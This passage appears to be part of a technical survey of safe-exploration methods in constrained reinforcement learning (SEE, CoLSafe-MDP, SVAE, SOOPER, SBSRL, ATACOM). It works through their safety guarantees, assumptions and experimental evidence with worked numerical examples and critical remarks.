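If the operator recomputes the limit after every run, the wider time-uniform limit applies, and $\alpha$ after 100 trials is 0.24 instead of 0.27. Raising the confidence level of the original interval from 95% to 99.9% also lowers $\alpha$ only modestly, from 0.27 to 0.23.

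### Who bears the risk of the first trials

Like any policy drawn once per run, this one meets the budget only on average over the draw. Before the first trial, the operator can only promise that the expected cost of a fast run won't exceed 6.21. If breakdowns injure the people working next to the machine, those present during the fast runs bear the risk, and people in later runs benefit from what the operator learned.

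The operator can spread the risk by randomising at every working step instead of once per run. Without data, the machine can then run fast in 6% of its working steps. After the 100 trials, it can do so in 20%, the limit computed earlier. No run has an expected cost above 1.5, although the actual cost of some runs will still exceed 1.5 by chance. This lowers the value by 0.12 without data and by 0.06 after 100 trials, which seems a small loss when different people are exposed in different runs.

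Neither arrangement protects anyone in the up to 5% of data sets for which the confidence limit is wrong.

### Reachable states and irreversible mistakes

Averaging doesn't help when a single violation, such as a rover rolling over, is unacceptable. The constraint then applies to every state, and checking only the current state isn't enough. A car that is 10 metres from a wall and needs 12 metres to stop hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision.

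In the method of Yang and colleagues, the learner collects data only inside a "feasible zone". This is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every next state possible under the model also belongs to the zone. More data rule out more transitions, which enlarges the zone and lets the learner collect more data. Their algorithm, SEE, alternates between refining the model and enlarging the zone until neither changes.

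Using the data as fully as possible would require solving an NP-hard problem, so SEE uses a faster test that may fail to rule out some impossible transitions. Missing them makes the zone smaller than it needs to be, which reduces performance but not safety. Yang and colleagues report no violations on classic control tasks. Their theory assumes a deterministic environment in which similar states and actions lead to similar next states.

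Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a rover on a grid. The rover knows where each move leads but doesn't know how safe each cell is. It starts in cells known to be safe, and it knows a constant $L$ that limits how much the safety score $g$ can change per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is the lower confidence limit for a cell $s'$ already known to be safe, another cell $s$ also counts as safe when

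$$l(s') - L\,\|s - s'\| \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable score. For example, let the score be minus the slope and the steepest acceptable slope 29 degrees, so that $h = -\tan 29° = -0.554$. With $L = 0.08$ per cell and a lower limit of −0.40, an adjacent cell has a score of at least −0.48 and counts as safe. For a cell two steps away, the guaranteed score is only −0.56, so the rover needs more data.

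The rover may enter a new cell only if it can get there ("reachability") and back ("returnability") through safe cells. Suppose a crater has a flat floor but walls too steep to climb. The floor satisfies the constraint, but the rover would be trapped there. Returnability rules out such irreversible moves.

Irreversible damage also undermines guarantees based on an expected budget, because these usually assume that every episode starts afresh. If a fast step could destroy the machine, its discounted cost in that run would be at most 9, a figure that excludes all the later runs the damage would prevent.

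### Cheaper calculations for safe exploration

Many safe exploration methods estimate unknown functions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. The standard computation time grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long, which is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer.

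The algorithm of Murali and colleagues, CoLSafe-MDP, instead averages the measurements taken near each cell. A new measurement changes only the running sums of nearby cells, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data. With a box-shaped neighbourhood of radius $\lambda$ and $N$ measurements in it, the error limit is

$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{2S\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}\right)},$$

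where $\sigma$ bounds the measurement noise and $S$ is the number of cells. The second term shrinks with more data. The first doesn't, because neighbouring cells may really have different scores. For the settings of their synthetic test, with 400 cells, $L = 0.08$ and $\sigma = 0.04$, reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 100 measurements near each cell. The method saves computation but needs more steps in the environment.

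They also simulated a rover on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, with randomly generated rewards. The baseline was SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm that uses Gaussian processes.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward in the reward phase | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The difference in computing time is convincing, but a difference of one violation to none is weak evidence about safety. Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm found 1,979 safe states and the baseline 674. A 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells. They kept the hyperparameters from the synthetic test and don't show that the terrain is as smooth as $L = 0.08$ requires. If neighbouring slopes differ by more than this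 allows, the proof doesn't apply to this test.

### Step-wise constraints without a known safe policy

Zuo and colleagues assume only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. The learner doesn't know this policy and may violate the constraint while learning. Working backwards from the last step, they call an action safe if its mean cost is at most $\tau$ and every possible next state offers a safe action. This definition also excludes actions that might lead to a state with no safe action.

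Their algorithm, SVAE, keeps an action as a candidate until the lower confidence limit on its cost exceeds $\tau$, or until the learner has seen it lead to a state with no candidate actions left. SVAE is optimistic about cost, the opposite of the main method, so the learner may keep trying an unsafe action until it has enough evidence to rule it out.

Suppose an action's mean cost exceeds the threshold by $\Delta$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ruling it out takes $1/\Delta^2$ trials. Each trial adds $\Delta$ to the violation, so the total is $1/\Delta$. An excess of 0.5 takes four trials and adds 2, while an excess of 0.01 takes 10,000 trials and adds 100. Most of the total violation can therefore come from actions that are barely unsafe. Judging safety by this total may be acceptable when the harm is wear, but a small total doesn't make an injury in one of the four severe trials less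 serious. Rare dead ends are also hard to detect. If an action leads to one only once in 1,000 tries, the learner needs, on average, 1,000 trials of that action for each visit to the dead end.

Without a minimum excess, the bound on total violation is $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$, again up to constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the second term alone is 10 million. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the total violation over a million episodes cannot exceed 10 million anyway, so the bound is informative only for much longer runs.

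A constraint can also make learning easier. If it removes the actions with random consequences, the remaining policies have returns that vary less, and the learner needs less data to compare them. Zuo and colleagues prove that when no safe policy's return varies, regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. They also prove that identifying unsafe actions can still add to the regret in this case.

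### Exploring with a policy prior

Robots have continuous states and actions, so the learner can't keep a count for every pair. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy, the "prior", which developers train in a simulator or on old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, runs a new policy and switches to the prior when the new policy threatens to use up the budget. At step $t$, it allows action $a$ only if

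$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a) < b.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ now and following the prior afterwards. The estimate adds a penalty wherever the learned model of the dynamics is uncertain.

The learner improves the new policy inside that model. A simulated run ends when the prior would take over, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would still earn. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can earn more by staying in control. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration and makes the estimate $Q_c$ less pessimistic over time, which lets the robot explore further.

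Wendl and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, a prior that is safe under every initially plausible model, and dynamics from a known class of smooth functions. Under these assumptions, they state that every episode meets the budget with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$. The information gain $\Gamma$ measures how much the learner can still find out about the dynamics, and it grows with $N$. The bound guarantees that average regret vanishes only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which restricts the function class considerably.

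The machine example gives some reason to doubt the safety claim. Suppose the operator knows every probability and uses "always slow" as the prior. One fast step followed by "always slow" has a cost value of 0.98, below the budget of 1.5, so the rule allows "fast" from the start and at least until the first breakdown. But running fast until the first breakdown and slow ever after has a cost value of 1.57. This happens because the rule checks one step ahead at a time. It allows further risks in runs without a breakdown, which have budget left, while runs with an early breakdown may already have exceeded the budget. The machine has only two states, so it isn't a formal counterexample to a theorem about continuous states with Gaussian noise. However, nothing in those assumptions obviously prevents the same problem, so a user with a very random system should leave a margin below the budget.

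The practical version also departs from the theory by replacing the assumed function class with an ensemble of neural networks and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and the penalty is then too small. The theorem doesn't cover that case, so the evidence for this version is experimental.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car, with priors trained under slightly different dynamics. They compared it with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and two standard constrained methods, CRPO and a primal-dual algorithm. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, with five seeds per task, and no other method that met the constraint clearly beat it on reward. It also stayed within the budget when the experimenters disturbed the actions with random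 noise that didn't fit the method's noise assumptions. The reported costs are averages, generally over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

In a later experiment, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the simulator-trained prior, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. In a second test, which used a prior trained on about ten minutes of real driving, the car also met the constraint.

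### Testing a policy against sampled models

Vignola and colleagues check the constraint on a finite number of plausible models instead of considering the worst case over all of them. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and allows a policy to run only if its cost value is at most $b - \Delta_\zeta$ in all $M$ models. As data arrive, it adjusts the sampled models so that they stay within the current confidence limits.

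The proof requires at least one sampled model to be within $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. The safety margin then covers the remaining difference:

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps per episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The theory also assumes that some policy stays below the budget by a margin under every initially plausible model. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm runs then meets the budget, and the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. "Near-optimal" refers only to policies that the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe ones, so the learner won't find any better safe policy that lies beyond a gap of unsafe ones.

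To encourage exploration, SBSRL requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, whereas SOOPER adds a bonus for it. The requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest estimated reward already meets it. The learner stops exploring when no safe policy can meet the requirement any more.

The theorem's requirements are far from practical. For four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the margin is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. A margin of 1 would require one of the sampled models to match the true dynamics to within 0.000005 everywhere. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples. For a 95% chance that at least one of 30 is close enough, each would need a 9.5% chance, which is hardly plausible at that precision. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large and say that far fewer were enough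 in practice.

Their main simulations also depart from the theorem by drawing each transition independently, instead of using one sampled model for a whole run, and by penalizing violations instead of excluding them. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum and to swing up a pole on a cart. The average violations below compare three sampling methods over five seeds, using the worst episode from each seed.

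| Sampling method | Pendulum, budget 6 | Cart and pole, budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models drawn once at the start, as in the theorem | 0 | 0 |
| New models drawn after each update | 0 | 0.0057 |
| Transitions drawn independently | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation reported with the 0.0057 would be the same if one seed had a violation of 0.028 and four had none. A version that checked only the average model violated the constraint in both tasks. This is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty matters, even if the exact conditions of the proof don't hold.

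For more complex robots, Vignola and colleagues use five neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, and they state that the guarantees don't apply to this version. They report that in five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, it stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than the safe baselines, including SOOPER. MBPO, a similar method without pessimism about cost, exceeded the budget in some tasks.

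They also trained a race car in the same kind of test as Wendl and colleagues, after collecting 25,000 real transitions with a safe policy. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. They report that SBSRL stayed within the budget over 75 episodes on each of three seeds, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. Even if all 225 episodes were independent and within budget, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of episodes over budget would be 1.3%. The published curves are averaged over the seeds, which could hide a single episode over budget.

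### What caution costs

How fast a cautious learner can learn depends strongly on how much of the budget its baseline leaves unused. With a budget of 0.8 instead of 1.5, "always slow" leaves only 0.044 unused. Without data, the operator could choose "always fast" with a probability of 0.008, so the first fast run would come after about 125 runs on average, compared with seven with a budget of 1.5. Easing the constraint during learning would speed this up, but it would expose whoever is present in the early runs to more risk.

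The neural versions show a similar trade-off. In SOOPER, a larger penalty for uncertainty made the learner satisfy the constraint more reliably, while a smaller one gave better performance. Too large an exploration bonus sends the learner to uncertain states that are irrelevant to the task. In SBSRL, using more than five networks increased the distance from the budget and slightly lowered the reward.

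Some of the slowdown comes from restrictions that don't make anything safer. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies ATACOM, a safety layer for robots that modifies actions near the boundary of the safe region. The original version weakens movements both towards and away from the boundary, so a robot that gets close has trouble leaving. The paper's variant changes only the actions that bring the robot closer. The paper reports that this significantly speeds up learning and sometimes improves the final performance. The variant keeps the original's safety guarantee, which requires a perfect model of the robot and the constraints.

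A more capable baseline also helps the agent learn faster. Wendl and colleagues made the goal in a navigation task smaller and compared two baselines for keeping the robot safe, a hand-written braking rule and a policy trained on the original, larger goal. Both met the constraint, but learning was slower with the braking rule. The trained policy keeps the robot moving towards places where it can earn a reward, instead of stopping it.
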